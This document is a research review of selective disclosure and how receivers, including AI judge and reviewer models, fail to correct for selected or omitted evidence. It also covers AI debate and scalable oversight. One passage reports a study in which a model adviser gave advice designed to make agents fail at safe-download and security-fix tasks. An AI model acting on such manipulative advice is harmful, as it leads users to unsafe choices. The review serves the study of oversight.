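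### Incomplete evidence and automated reviewers

Many chatbots search for documents and answer from the few they retrieve. If those documents all favor one side, a careful judge should ask whether the search missed evidence for the other. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested a milder case by giving models only part of the evidence for the correct answer. The models' confidence rose slightly, much as it did with the full evidence. That rise may have been reasonable, because partial evidence for a correct answer should raise confidence somewhat. A test of selection neglect would need documents chosen to favor a wrong answer.

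Automated reviewers of scientific papers face a harder problem. In the 2025 study by Luo and colleagues, a model had to find four faults, including selected results, easy tests and leaked test data. Its accuracy across all four was 51% when it saw only the paper and 74% when it also saw the logs and code.

A reader who cannot detect selection can still allow for it. If half of all papers report selected results and nobody can tell which, the right response is to trust every paper somewhat less. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the model made this correction.

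### Recognizing a problem and allowing for it

Several of these models could identify spin but did not adjust their ratings for it. When Yun and colleagues asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were more affected by spin than the human experts.

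Newer models show a similar gap between judging advice and acting on it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The models had to find a safe download, choose a good deal among online listings, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. At each step, GPT-5 gave them advice that was either helpful or designed to make them fail. The models succeeded in about 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with harmful advice.

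Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to estimate how useful it would be to follow the advice. On a scale from −1 to 1, all six gave harmful advice a negative average rating and helpful advice a positive one. The researchers also built a procedure that uses these estimates to decide when a model should follow its adviser. With this procedure, models given harmful advice performed about as well as they did without advice. The estimates thus contained information that the models had not used in their decisions. But the study had only 24 tasks, and because the adviser could lie, it does not show how the models would respond to advice that was true but selective.

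Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have shown no clear advantage. In Wu and colleagues' short scenarios, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 followed the rational model less closely than the best conventional models did. DeepSeek-R1 ignored motives almost entirely when advising a user, although it took them into account when it received the recommendation itself. These models are now old, and Wu and colleagues ran them only 10 times per condition. In the 2026 bargaining study, the reasoning models were about as credulous as the Claude models, which ran without extended reasoning.

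Explicit warnings work better, though not perfectly. When Yun and colleagues told models whether an abstract contained spin, the effect of spin on the benefit rating fell from 3.38 points to 1.94. When they asked models to look for spin and then rate the treatment in the same reply, the effect fell to 1.14. Labels the models had produced themselves in a separate step helped less. They reduced the effect to 2.59 points for the cancer abstracts and did not change it for the other specialties.

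A smaller effect of spin does not prove that a model judges evidence better. In one example, asking GPT-4o Mini to look for spin before rating lowered its score for the spun abstract from 7 to 4, but also lowered its score for the neutral one from 3 to 2. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general tendency to give lower scores.

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how language models judge selected evidence. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses it to study models that change their answers when a user objects. The method separates sensitivity, which is how well a model distinguishes justified objections from unjustified ones, from response bias, which is how readily it changes its answer whether or not the objection is justified.

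The same method would work for selected evidence. Suppose a judge lowers its rating for 80% of selected samples and 60% of random ones. After a warning, the figures are 95% and 85%. In the standard model, sensitivity is the difference between the positions of the two percentages on a normal curve. This gives 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 before the warning and 1.64 − 1.04 = 0.60 after it. The warning has made the judge more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds of sample apart.

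### A test with one letter

The four-letter game of Farina and colleagues could test how well a judge model corrects for selection. The prompt would include the probability of each letter in the good and bad states, an A, and the information that this A is the best of 1, 10 or 50 letters. The judge would estimate the probability of the good state. The correct answers are 0.82, 0.60 and 0.50, respectively.

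The test also needs a letter drawn at random from a large pool, because otherwise a judge that discounts all evidence could pass. The table compares the correct answers with those of two judges, one that takes letters at face value and one that always moves its answer halfway back to 0.50.

| What the judge sees | Correct | Face-value judge | Distrustful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An A drawn at random from 50 letters | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
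| An A, the best of 10 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| An A, the best of 50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| A B, the best of 10 | under 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The distrustful judge is nearly right about an A that is the best of ten, but only by luck. It underrates the random A and greatly overrates the B.

Other biases could distort the results unless the experimenters control for them. Models often favor whatever comes first. When Luo and colleagues had Agent Laboratory choose four tests from a randomly ordered list of 20, it took the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. Cheng and colleagues also found that the order of the evidence affected verdicts. Order cannot matter when the test shows a single letter, but if it later shows several, the experimenters should shuffle them and keep every prompt the same length. They should also change the probabilities from one problem to the next,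 in case a model has seen the published example in its training data.

The experimenters could test separately whether a model knows the rule and whether it uses it, by asking in one conversation how a receiver should correct for selection and in another only for the probability. The conversations must be separate because the first question would be a hint for the second. A third version could hide the same problem in a realistic task. For example, an agent might mention in passing in its report that it ran a program 50 times and attached the best result. A model that answers correctly in the first two versions but not the third can make the correction but does not do so unprompted.

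Finally, the experimenters would leave out the pool size, as most real prompts do. To still have a correct answer for comparison, they could tell the judge that half of all senders have one letter and half have fifty. The correct probability after an A would then be 0.57. Or they could ask the judge afterwards how many letters it had assumed. If it answers ten but gave a probability of 0.82, it failed to correct for selection. If it answers one, it may not have considered that the letter might have been selected.

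## Opposed advocates as a remedy

A receiver who fails to ask what one sender left out may still hear it from another. Courts depend on this when they hear both sides of a case. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or remove the need for a skeptical receiver. The key condition is that, for every wrong decision, some party who knows the facts would gain by revealing them.

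In the 1-to-5 example, suppose a competitor also knows the number and wants the receiver's estimate to be low, and the receiver always takes silence to mean 3. The seller proves a 4 or a 5, and the competitor proves a 1 or a 2. When the number is 3, both stay silent, and the receiver guesses correctly. The receiver therefore gets every number right without asking why anyone stayed silent.

The argument fails if the parties share an interest. If the other informed party is the seller's distributor, who also wants a high estimate, neither party reveals a 1 or a 2, and the receiver overrates the products they stay silent about by one point, just as with a single seller.

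The remedy also fails to the extent that the opponent lacks information. If the competitor knows the number only half the time, 40% of products go undisclosed instead of 60%, and the receiver overrates those by 0.75 points. Averaged over all products, the overestimate falls from 0.6 points to 0.3. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated receiver, and that in some settings a good decision requires both competition and skepticism.

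### Juries that take evidence at face value

Litigants often have more evidence than they show. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) model a jury that starts out biased and treats the evidence litigants select as a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, explains the model with a coin. The jury wants to know p, the chance of heads, which both litigants already know. Each litigant pays for every flip. The plaintiff shows only heads and the defendant only tails. If H and T are the numbers shown, the jury's estimate is

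(H + a) / (H + T + a + b),

where a and b are imaginary heads and tails that represent the jury's initial belief.

A simplified calculation shows why this can work. One more head raises the estimate in proportion to T + b, and one more tail lowers it in proportion to H + a. A head takes 1/p flips on average, and a tail takes 1/(1 − p). If flips cost both sides the same and both have the same amount at stake, each side stops when another item would cost more than it gains. This happens when

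p × (T + b) = (1 − p) × (H + a),

which makes the jury's estimate exactly p. The rarer kind of evidence costs more to find, so its owner shows less of it.

Suppose p is 20%, but the jury starts with a = 3 imaginary heads and b = 1 imaginary tail, a belief of 75%. A flip costs $1, and each percentage point of the estimate is worth $5 to either side. The plaintiff then shows 13 heads and the defendant 63 tails. The jury now counts 16 heads out of 80 flips, including the imaginary ones, and estimates p at 20%.

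If each percentage point is worth only 50 cents, the plaintiff does better to show nothing and rely on the jury's bias. The defendant shows about seven tails, and the jury estimates 27%. Unequal costs also distort the estimate, which is 33% if the stakes are high but the plaintiff's flips cost half as much as the defendant's.

Whether competition removes a jury's bias also depends on the kind of bias. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) replaced the jury's biased initial belief with a tendency to give one side's evidence too much weight, and found that competition no longer removed the bias and could make it worse. For example, if a jury with no initial belief counts every head twice, it again arrives at 33%, even though the litigants still show heads and tails in the true proportion.

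### Equal time and equal opportunity

In the coin model, the cost of flips limits how much rare evidence each side shows. If the evidence already exists and is free to show, something else has to limit how much is shown. Cao and Sun propose controlling how prominent each piece of evidence can be.

In one example, a study's result is 9 with probability 1/5 and 4 with probability 4/5, so the average is 5. One advocate wants the receiver's estimate to be high, and the other wants it to be low. The receiver simply averages the results they show. If the advocates show equal numbers of 9s and 4s, the receiver estimates 6.5, even though both sides have had equal time and every result is genuine.

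Now suppose each advocate owns 100 studies, and each study has a reserved space of equal size. An advocate may leave a space empty but cannot use it for another study. In a typical sample, the first advocate fills 20 spaces with 9s and the second fills 80 with 4s. The average is

(20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5.

Both advocates had the same opportunity to present studies, but one used more of it. The rule works because an advocate who withholds a study gives up that study's influence. If the first advocate could use the space for its 80 withheld studies to give its 20 favorable ones more weight, and the second could do the same with its 20 empty spaces, the estimate would return to 6.5.

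Neither advocate needs to know in advance that 5 is the right answer. The first gains by showing any result above the current average, and the second by showing any result below it. Their choices settle at a value c where the upward and downward pressures are equal:

1/2 × 1/5 × (9 − c) = 1/2 × 4/5 × (c − 4),

which gives c = 5. If the first advocate had two thirds of the total prominence, the same calculation would give 5.67.

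Equal opportunity gives the right answer here because both advocates draw on the same kind of evidence. If one side's studies tend to produce higher results than the other's, the correct division of opportunity may be unequal. It may also depend on the fact the receiver is trying to learn, in which case no division fixed in advance can be right in every case.

Even when the average is right, the estimate is less precise than it would be with full disclosure. By Cao and Sun's formula, the variance of the estimate in the 9-and-4 example is 36% higher when there are many studies, so the receiver would need about 36% more studies to get the same precision as with full disclosure.

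The rule would also be hard to enforce. Someone would have to register the studies before the results were known, set how prominently each would be presented, and stop advocates from splitting a favorable study into several entries. Cao and Sun offer such a policy evidence panel only as a hypothetical example.

The letter game of Farina and colleagues shows how equal time helps and where it falls short. Suppose two advocates see the same pool of letters and each shows one. The advocate for the good state shows the best letter, and the advocate for the bad state shows the worst. The next table gives the receiver's expected squared error as a share of the prior variance, as before.

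| Pool size N | Naive receiver, one advocate | Rational receiver, one advocate | Naive receiver, two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 65% | 55% |
| 10 | 115% | 79% | 72% |
| 50 | 140% | over 99% | over 99% |

With ten letters, a naive receiver who hears both sides does better than a rational receiver who hears only one side. Some of this advantage comes from seeing two letters, since two random letters would give an error of 62%. But with fifty letters, the receiver nearly always sees an A and a D, which cancel out. The opposing advocate keeps the receiver from being misled, but the receiver learns almost nothing. Reserved spaces would preserve the information that equal time loses here, because the receiver would see how many As and Ds there were.

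### What advocates cost

Opposed advocates may also affect how much evidence anyone gathers. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole argue that it can be hard to motivate one investigator to look for evidence on both sides. If the investigator's reward depends on the decision, finding evidence for both sides may leave the decision unchanged and earn the investigator nothing. Two advocates who each argue for one side have a clearer reason to search, but also a reason to hide evidence that hurts their case.

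Shin (1998) compared hearings between opposed parties to an inquiry by the arbitrator alone. The hearing can be better even if neither party is better informed than the arbitrator would be, because a rational arbitrator can learn from a party's silence. If one party is more likely to have evidence, the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on that party. This advantage depends on drawing inferences from silence, which naive receivers fail to do.

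Adding senders can even make a rational receiver worse off when disclosure is costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that each sender may then disclose less because the others are also informing the receiver. A sender expects the others' evidence to partly correct any undue suspicion that its silence creates, so it has less reason to disclose.

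An opponent without evidence can still question the other side's account. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a plaintiff who may have withheld an unfavorable document and a defendant who can suggest this by cross-examining the plaintiff. The court is rational but cannot see whether the document exists. Cross-examination sometimes exposes concealment, but it can also make an honest witness look dishonest.

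Suppose plaintiffs have shown favorable evidence in 90 cases, and 60 of them deserve to win. Of the other 30, 15 have withheld a damaging document and 15 have shown everything. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 90 and is wrong 30 times. Now suppose cross-examination discredits all 15 who withheld a document and a third of the 75 honest plaintiffs. The court finds against these 40 plaintiffs, 20 of whom deserved to win, and still finds for 10 who deserved to lose. It makes 30 mistakes, as before, but now 20 of them favor the defendant.

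In Fluet and Lanzi's model, the defendant wants to discredit as many plaintiffs as possible, and stops only when the court would no longer believe that at least half of them deserve to lose. At that point, finding against the discredited plaintiffs creates as many errors as it prevents. The prospect of cross-examination also gives the plaintiff less reason to search for evidence, since the evidence is less likely to win the case. Cross-examination alone therefore makes decisions worse.

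Redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions, can undo some of this damage. Suppose it restores the credibility of three fifths of the honest plaintiffs who had failed and one fifth of the dishonest ones. The court's mistakes then fall from 30 to 24. The plaintiff still has less reason to gather evidence than without cross-examination, so the overall effect depends on how much evidence is lost.

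### Experiments with competing senders

Most laboratory experiments on competition test rival sellers, who are not necessarily opposed advocates. A restaurant may want customers to think less of a rival, but it may not know the rival's hygiene grade.

In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) had 173 people at the University of Nottingham play a version of the five-number game for 30 rounds without feedback. In one treatment, each receiver faced one sender. In the other, each receiver faced two senders with separate secret numbers, guessed both numbers and chose a preferred sender. Only one of the two senders got paid, with a 75% chance that it was the preferred one.

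| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 2s disclosed | 24.6% | 41.3% |
| 3s disclosed | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| 4s disclosed | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Average withheld number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Over-guessing | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Competition made senders disclose more but did not make receivers significantly more skeptical. The numbers still hidden were lower, so receivers overestimated them by more. Seeing one sender's number when the other disclosed nothing did not help receivers either, much as in Farina and Leccese's experiment with two numbers.

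Receivers nevertheless earned more with two senders, mainly because they had to guess less often. They could also avoid silent senders, and almost always did. When one sender disclosed a 2 and the other stayed silent, for example, receivers preferred the disclosed 2 about 95% of the time, which was safer for them than an unknown number. When Sheth compared earnings as if receivers had been equally likely to face either sender, the gain remained, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.054).

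In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, Penczynski, Koch and Zhang (2025) report an experiment where buyers bid for goods. Competition again made sellers disclose more, but it also made buyers more naive, which offset the benefit. Describing the market as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. The researchers suggest that buyers are less careful because they think competition protects them. If so, a firm could benefit from making its market look more competitive than it is.

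Competition increased disclosure in both experiments, but the results differ on whether buyers benefit. In Sheth's game, receivers knew a disclosed number exactly and could prefer the sender who disclosed it. Buyers who must interpret selective reports and decide how much to bid have more chances to make mistakes, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show that this explains the results.

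Theory also gives reasons to expect rival firms to exploit naive buyers. Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) model two firms that choose both prices and what to disclose. Cursed consumers can still lose out, particularly if the firms' products differ in quality, few consumers are cursed and average quality is high.

Competition can do more harm when senders are free to lie. *Trust me* (2022) reports an experiment in which competition left both buyers and sellers worse off. A seller with a poor product may feel more pressure to lie when a rival might win the sale, and those lies make it harder for buyers to find the better seller.

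### AI models that argue before a judge

AI debate resembles a courtroom more than these markets do. Two language models argue for opposite answers before a judge who is less capable or less informed than they are. If one model quotes a passage out of context, the other can help its own case by supplying the context. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong.

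In a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues, people answered difficult reading questions no more accurately after seeing short arguments for both sides. Khan and colleagues had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters could read a story that the judge could not see, and the judge could tell which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Language models judging the debates chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges chose it 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

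The story gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, and an opponent should help most in that situation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also covered mathematics, coding and logic. Debate was better than consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. Judges did better with debate than alone on reading tasks where the text was hidden from them, but results were mixed when they could see the same material as the debaters. Almost any judge can use a missing fact that an opponent supplies, but a judge benefits from hearing about an error in a proof only if they can follow the point.

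Both 2024 studies used models that are now well out of date. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), a more recent study with human judges, found that people judged disputed factual claims more accurately after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after hearing one. People with mainstream views benefited more than skeptics, so hearing both sides did not fully overcome their existing beliefs.

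These experiments do not isolate selective disclosure. Debaters can make false claims and bad arguments as well as leave things out, and a judge who hears two models receives more material than a judge who hears one. To measure how opposed advocates affect selective disclosure alone, researchers could restrict the models to genuine quotations and give the judge the same number of quotations from one model or from two opposed ones.

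## Feedback, prompts and disclosure rules as remedies

A diner choosing a restaurant or a doctor reading a journal usually has no opposing advocate to supply what the sender left out. Other remedies aim to improve the receiver's reasoning, make omissions easier to notice, or restrict what the sender may leave out.

### Prompts to think about what is missing

Consumer psychologists call the tendency to overlook missing information "omission neglect". In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues ran three experiments on why people who know only a few features of a product judge it more extremely and confidently than those features justify.

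One remedy is to have people estimate the missing feature before they judge the product. Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, report that such a prompt made evaluations more moderate in an earlier study, *Debiasing omission neglect* by Kardes, Posavac and colleagues (2006). Thinking in concrete terms also seems to help. In *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found that it made people more sensitive to missing information and more moderate in their judgments.

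But a more moderate judgment can be less accurate. Suppose a clinic shows four ratings of 90 and leaves out a fifth, on which the average clinic scores 75. A patient who ignores the gap gives the clinic 90 overall, and one who fills it with the average gives it 87. If clinics hide only low scores, and the hidden scores average 63, the right figure is 84.6, so the second patient is closer. But if the four visible ratings are all 60, filling the gap with the average raises the overall rating from 60 to 63, when the right figure is 60.6. In this case the prompt makes the patient's judgment worse, because the patient fills the gap without asking why the rating is missing.

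In one of Sah and Read's experiments, online participants rated how likely they were to choose a doctor whose trustworthiness rating was missing. Half of them estimated the missing rating before doing this, and the other half estimated it afterwards. Estimating first made no clear difference to their choices, and those who did so gave estimates nearly two points higher on a scale from 51 to 99.

In another experiment, with 709 people, some participants first considered why a doctor's patient satisfaction rating was missing and the lowest rating the doctor would post. Among participants who read that the doctor "did not provide" the rating, these questions reduced the likelihood of choosing the doctor from 42 to 36 on a 100-point scale. Among those who read that the doctor "declined to provide" it, the likelihood rose from 34 to 39, which could be due to chance. The questions therefore reduced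 the likelihood no more than the stronger label, "declined to provide", did by itself.

Even with these questions, participants did not follow their own reasoning very far. On average, they thought the doctor would post nothing below 3.24 stars. A doctor with that cutoff would hide ratings of 1, 2 and 3, which average 2 if they are equally common. Participants who answered the questions before estimating the hidden ratings guessed about 2.6. One-star ratings may be rarer than three-star ones, which would justify some of the difference.

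Gurney (2017) had participants play the sender before they played the receiver. This made no significant difference, even for those who had strategically withheld information themselves.

### What feedback has to reveal

Receivers in the five-number game nearly stopped guessing too high when they learned the true number after every round. Someone who believes that silent senders average 3 can discover the mistake only by learning what numbers those senders held. Seeing more disclosed numbers does not help. Learning only the size of an error does not help either, because if a guess of 3 is off by 2, the true number could be 1 or 5.

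Outside the laboratory, people often never learn the withheld fact. Suppose a meal makes one customer in 1,000 ill at a clean restaurant and one in 500 at a dirty one. After 100 meals, a diner has a 90% chance of never having fallen ill at the clean restaurant and an 82% chance at the dirty one. Eating at the dirty restaurant therefore teaches the diner very little about what a missing grade means.

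Even when the truth comes out, the receiver has to connect it with the earlier silence. Moviegoers find out that a film is bad, but they may not remember that critics had not seen it. Selected evidence is even harder to learn from. In the letter game, receivers saw the sender's whole pool after each round, but they were still too optimistic in the last 15 rounds. The letters were only rough evidence of the state, so a bad guess may have looked like bad luck.

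The VoxEU column on the five-number game concedes that informing every customer of a product's true quality afterwards would cost too much in most settings. It recommends publishing how often senders disclose at each quality level, but in the experimenters' later results, such statistics produced no significant improvement. This may be partly because few people would work out the average withheld number from these rates. A notice that gave the average itself would be easier to use.

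### Notices and stated pool sizes

Sah and Read also compared several ways of presenting the same missing trustworthiness rating. For each, they calculated a breakeven rating, at which patients would be equally likely to choose the doctor whether or not the doctor disclosed it. Doctors with ratings below the breakeven do better by not disclosing them.

The last column of the table shows how many points patients would overrate silent doctors by if ratings were spread evenly from 51 to 99 and every doctor below the breakeven stayed silent.

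| What the profile showed | Breakeven rating | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of trustworthiness | 87 | 18 |
| The label "Trustworthiness" and a blank space | 83 | 16 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77 | 13 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64 | 7 |

The breakeven ratings are approximate, because Sah and Read estimated them from patients' reactions to only three disclosed ratings, but their order is clear. A neutral notice such as "grade not posted" is probably somewhat better than a blank space, and wording that makes the sender's choice obvious works much better. In a separate experiment with 493 people, participants estimated a rating at 76 when the doctor "did not provide" it and at 77 when the researchers had removed it at random, which was not a significant difference. They estimated it at 70 when the doctor "refused to provide" it.

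A harsh label can be unfair to senders who have nothing to show. In a market like the one in Dye's model, it could also make receivers too suspicious. Separate notices for "inspected, grade not posted" and "not yet inspected" would avoid this, because diners would no longer have to guess whether a restaurant has a grade.

Notices worked best when people could compare several doctors. Sah and Read showed 117 students four profiles, including one of a doctor with a low trustworthiness rating and a strong conflict of interest. The students' likelihood of choosing this doctor was 45 out of 100 when the profile disclosed both facts, 48 when it said the doctor had "declined to disclose" them, 67 when it left the spaces for them blank, and 70 when it did not mention them. With only about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point advantage from declining rather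 than disclosing.

Sah and Read describe this as the maximum skepticism that game theory predicts. But the doctor's trustworthiness rating was 50, and the lowest possible was 30, so the students seem to have judged the doctor about as the hidden facts deserved rather than assuming the worst.

Making gaps visible may do little to change what senders disclose. In another of the experiments, 310 people wrote a doctor's profile, knowing that patients would see a blank next to anything they left out. Only 28% posted a trustworthiness rating of 50, while 88% posted one of 80. They considered what patients might think of a blank in just 9% of their explanations. A group of 56 doctors and other health professionals reasoned similarly.

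Selected information leaves no visible gap to label, so the nearest equivalent is to state the size of the pool it was chosen from. Farina and colleagues told every receiver the pool size, so their experiment does not show how much stating it helps. Receivers who saw an A chosen from fifty letters made about two thirds of the right correction. Stating the pool size would therefore remove about two thirds of the error for people who would otherwise take the A at face value, and less for people who already suspected selection. A vague warning such as "selected results" would probably help less than "best of 50", since a vague warning had no clear effect in the urn experiment.

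### What trial registration changed

Registering a clinical trial in advance creates a public record that the trial exists and which outcome is the main one. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-treatment trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, but only 2 of the 25 published later (8%) did, according to The Publication Plan's *Likelihood of “negative” publications from large NHLBI clinical trials has increased* (2015).

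Choosing the main outcome after seeing the results could produce a difference of this size, but only if researchers had many outcomes to choose from. If each outcome has an 8% chance of showing a benefit, a researcher who can pick the best of ten unrelated outcomes will find a benefit 57% of the time. Outcomes in a heart trial are usually related, so a researcher would need more than ten to reach 57%.

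According to the conclusions reprinted by beSpacific, registration had the strongest association with the trend, and neither a decline in industry sponsorship nor more frequent comparisons with active treatments easily explains it. Journals' preference for positive results does not explain it either, since BMJ (2015) reports that 88% of the trials were published. But standard care may also have improved over the same years, making it harder for new treatments to show a benefit. Irvin told Outsourcing-Pharma (2015) that they did not know whether trials for cancer, diabetes or other diseases had changed in the same way, though it would not surprise her.

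Registration has loopholes. Researchers who register a trial after seeing the data can name whichever outcome did best. Researchers who register on time can still emphasize a different outcome in the article or leave the trial unpublished, as happened with some of the antidepressant trials. Readers will notice only if they check the register.

When a doctor checks a register and sees that trials are missing, selected evidence becomes concealed evidence. The doctor still has to decide what the missing trials mean, and receivers in the letter game misread concealed evidence about as badly as selected evidence.

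### Rules about which facts to disclose

As the letter game showed, requiring a sender to disclose a certain number of items does little when the sender has many more to choose from. A seller who has 500 customer reviews and must post three can post the three most enthusiastic.

A stricter rule would specify which items to disclose. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, show that limiting a sender's choice can make disclosures more informative. Suppose a sender in the letter game can show only one letter and must show the first one drawn. The letter is then a random sample, and both naive and rational receivers have an expected squared error of 77% of the prior variance. If the sender can instead choose any letter from a pool of ten, the error is 115% for naive receivers and 79% for rational ones, so the rule helps both. With a pool of four,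 the rule reduces the naive receiver's error from 90% to 77% but raises the rational receiver's from 65% to 77%, because the rational receiver can no longer learn from the sender's choice.

Farina and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who requires candidates to describe particular aspects of their work experience. The recruiter could also ask for two letters of recommendation instead of one, which leaves less room for selection but takes longer to read. Summaries such as nutrition labels and bond ratings are quicker to read, but they leave out detail, and someone has to verify them.

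A fixed measure can also change what senders do. Farina and colleagues cite a 2003 study of cardiac surgery report cards, which found that hospitals and surgeons avoided high-risk patients and that sicker patients fared worse as a result.

### Mandates when firms compete on price

Cursed consumers think too well of firms that stay silent. Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Cursed Consumers and the Effectiveness of Consumer Protection Policies*, show that compulsory disclosure protects these consumers when there is only one seller, but can backfire when two firms compete. The same is true of consumer education and of disclosure by a third party, such as a website.

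Suppose one firm sells a good product worth $100 to any buyer, and a rival sells a worthless one and says nothing about its quality. Half of all products are good, so a naive buyer values the silent firm's product at $50. The good firm can win naive buyers only by charging $50 or less. If 60% of buyers are naive, the good firm earns more by selling to everyone at $50 than by selling only to the other 40% at $100. Everyone then buys the good product and gains $50.

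If a disclosure law requires a label that only half of the naive buyers notice, 30% of all buyers remain naive. The good firm could earn $70 per potential customer by charging $100 and selling only to the informed 70%, so it has less reason to compete for the rest. In the model's equilibrium, it charges between $70 and $100, and the bad firm charges between $20 and $50. The remaining naive buyers choose the worthless product about 64% of the time. If the law informed everyone, nobody would buy the worthless product, but the good firm would charge $100 and buyers would gain nothing.

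The problem arises only when the two firms differ in quality. If both are good or both are bad, competition drives their prices down to cost regardless of what buyers believe. Ispano and Schwardmann also consider policies that make every naive buyer somewhat more suspicious instead of fully informing some of them. Such policies never reduce the combined gains of firms and buyers, though they can still leave buyers worse off.

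Fishman and Hagerty (2003) give a different reason for mandates. If too few customers would understand a disclosure, a firm may not make it voluntarily. A mandate then benefits at least the customers who do understand it.

### Disclosures that are hard to read

Firms can comply with a mandate and still make the information hard to use, as senders did in the *Complex Disclosure* experiment. In the 2018 working paper, Jin and colleagues conclude that receivers understood senders were using complexity to hide bad news. In the published version, they suggest that receivers may have been naive about this, or overconfident about their ability to read a complex report. If overconfidence is the cause, a warning about senders' motives won't help much.

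Standard formats would remove the opportunity to obscure information through complexity, but a strict limit on complexity could also remove useful detail. Aghamolla and Smith (2022) point out in *Strategic complexity in disclosure* that managers use complex disclosures to obscure in some cases and to inform in others.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. But when advisers disclose that they stand to gain, clients learn about a motive without learning what the advisers left out. Clients still have to guess how far to discount the advice.

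Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that people generally discount advice too little when they learn that the adviser has a conflict of interest. They also found that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate more, because advisers feel morally free to do so and expect clients to discount what they say. Suppose an adviser overstates a value by $4 without disclosure and by $7 with it. If the client subtracts $2 after learning of the conflict, the client's estimate is $5 too high instead of $4.

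In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated a 2011 follow-up by the same three researchers and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. FORRT's database of replications lists the result as successful in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. But neither study found much evidence that clients became less accurate, so the harm to clients is less certain than the change in advisers' behavior. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had advisers who cared about their reputation inform clients about the value of coin jars. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

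Other experiments found that feedback, penalties or professional norms can prevent these harmful effects. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that the favorable results apply to medicine. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. All these experiments allow advisers to exaggerate, so they do not show how disclosing a conflict would affect an adviser who can only select among true facts.

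| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Best evidence | Known side effect or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to consider why a fact is missing | Receiver does not think about the gap | Small effect in Sah and Read | Thinking only about the missing value can raise estimates |
| Feedback that reveals withheld facts | Receiver misjudges what silence means | Over-guessing nearly disappeared in the five-number game | Costly, and often impossible |
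| Explicit notice of nondisclosure | Receiver overlooks the gap or the sender's choice | Breakeven fell from 83 with a blank space to 64 with "refused" in Sah and Read | Can be unfair to senders with nothing to disclose |
| Stated pool size | Receiver cannot tell how selected the evidence is | Partial correction in Farina and colleagues | No comparison with an unstated pool size |
| Trial registration | Hidden trials and outcomes chosen afterwards | Fewer positive trials after 2000 in Kaplan and Irvin | Readers must check the register |
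| Rule that specifies which items to show | Sender picks the best items | Theory in Fishman and Hagerty | Rational receivers can learn less |
| Compulsory disclosure | Sender stays silent | Theory for a single seller in Ispano and Schwardmann | Higher prices and hard-to-read reports |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Receiver overlooks the sender's motive | Mixed laboratory results | Advisers may exaggerate more |
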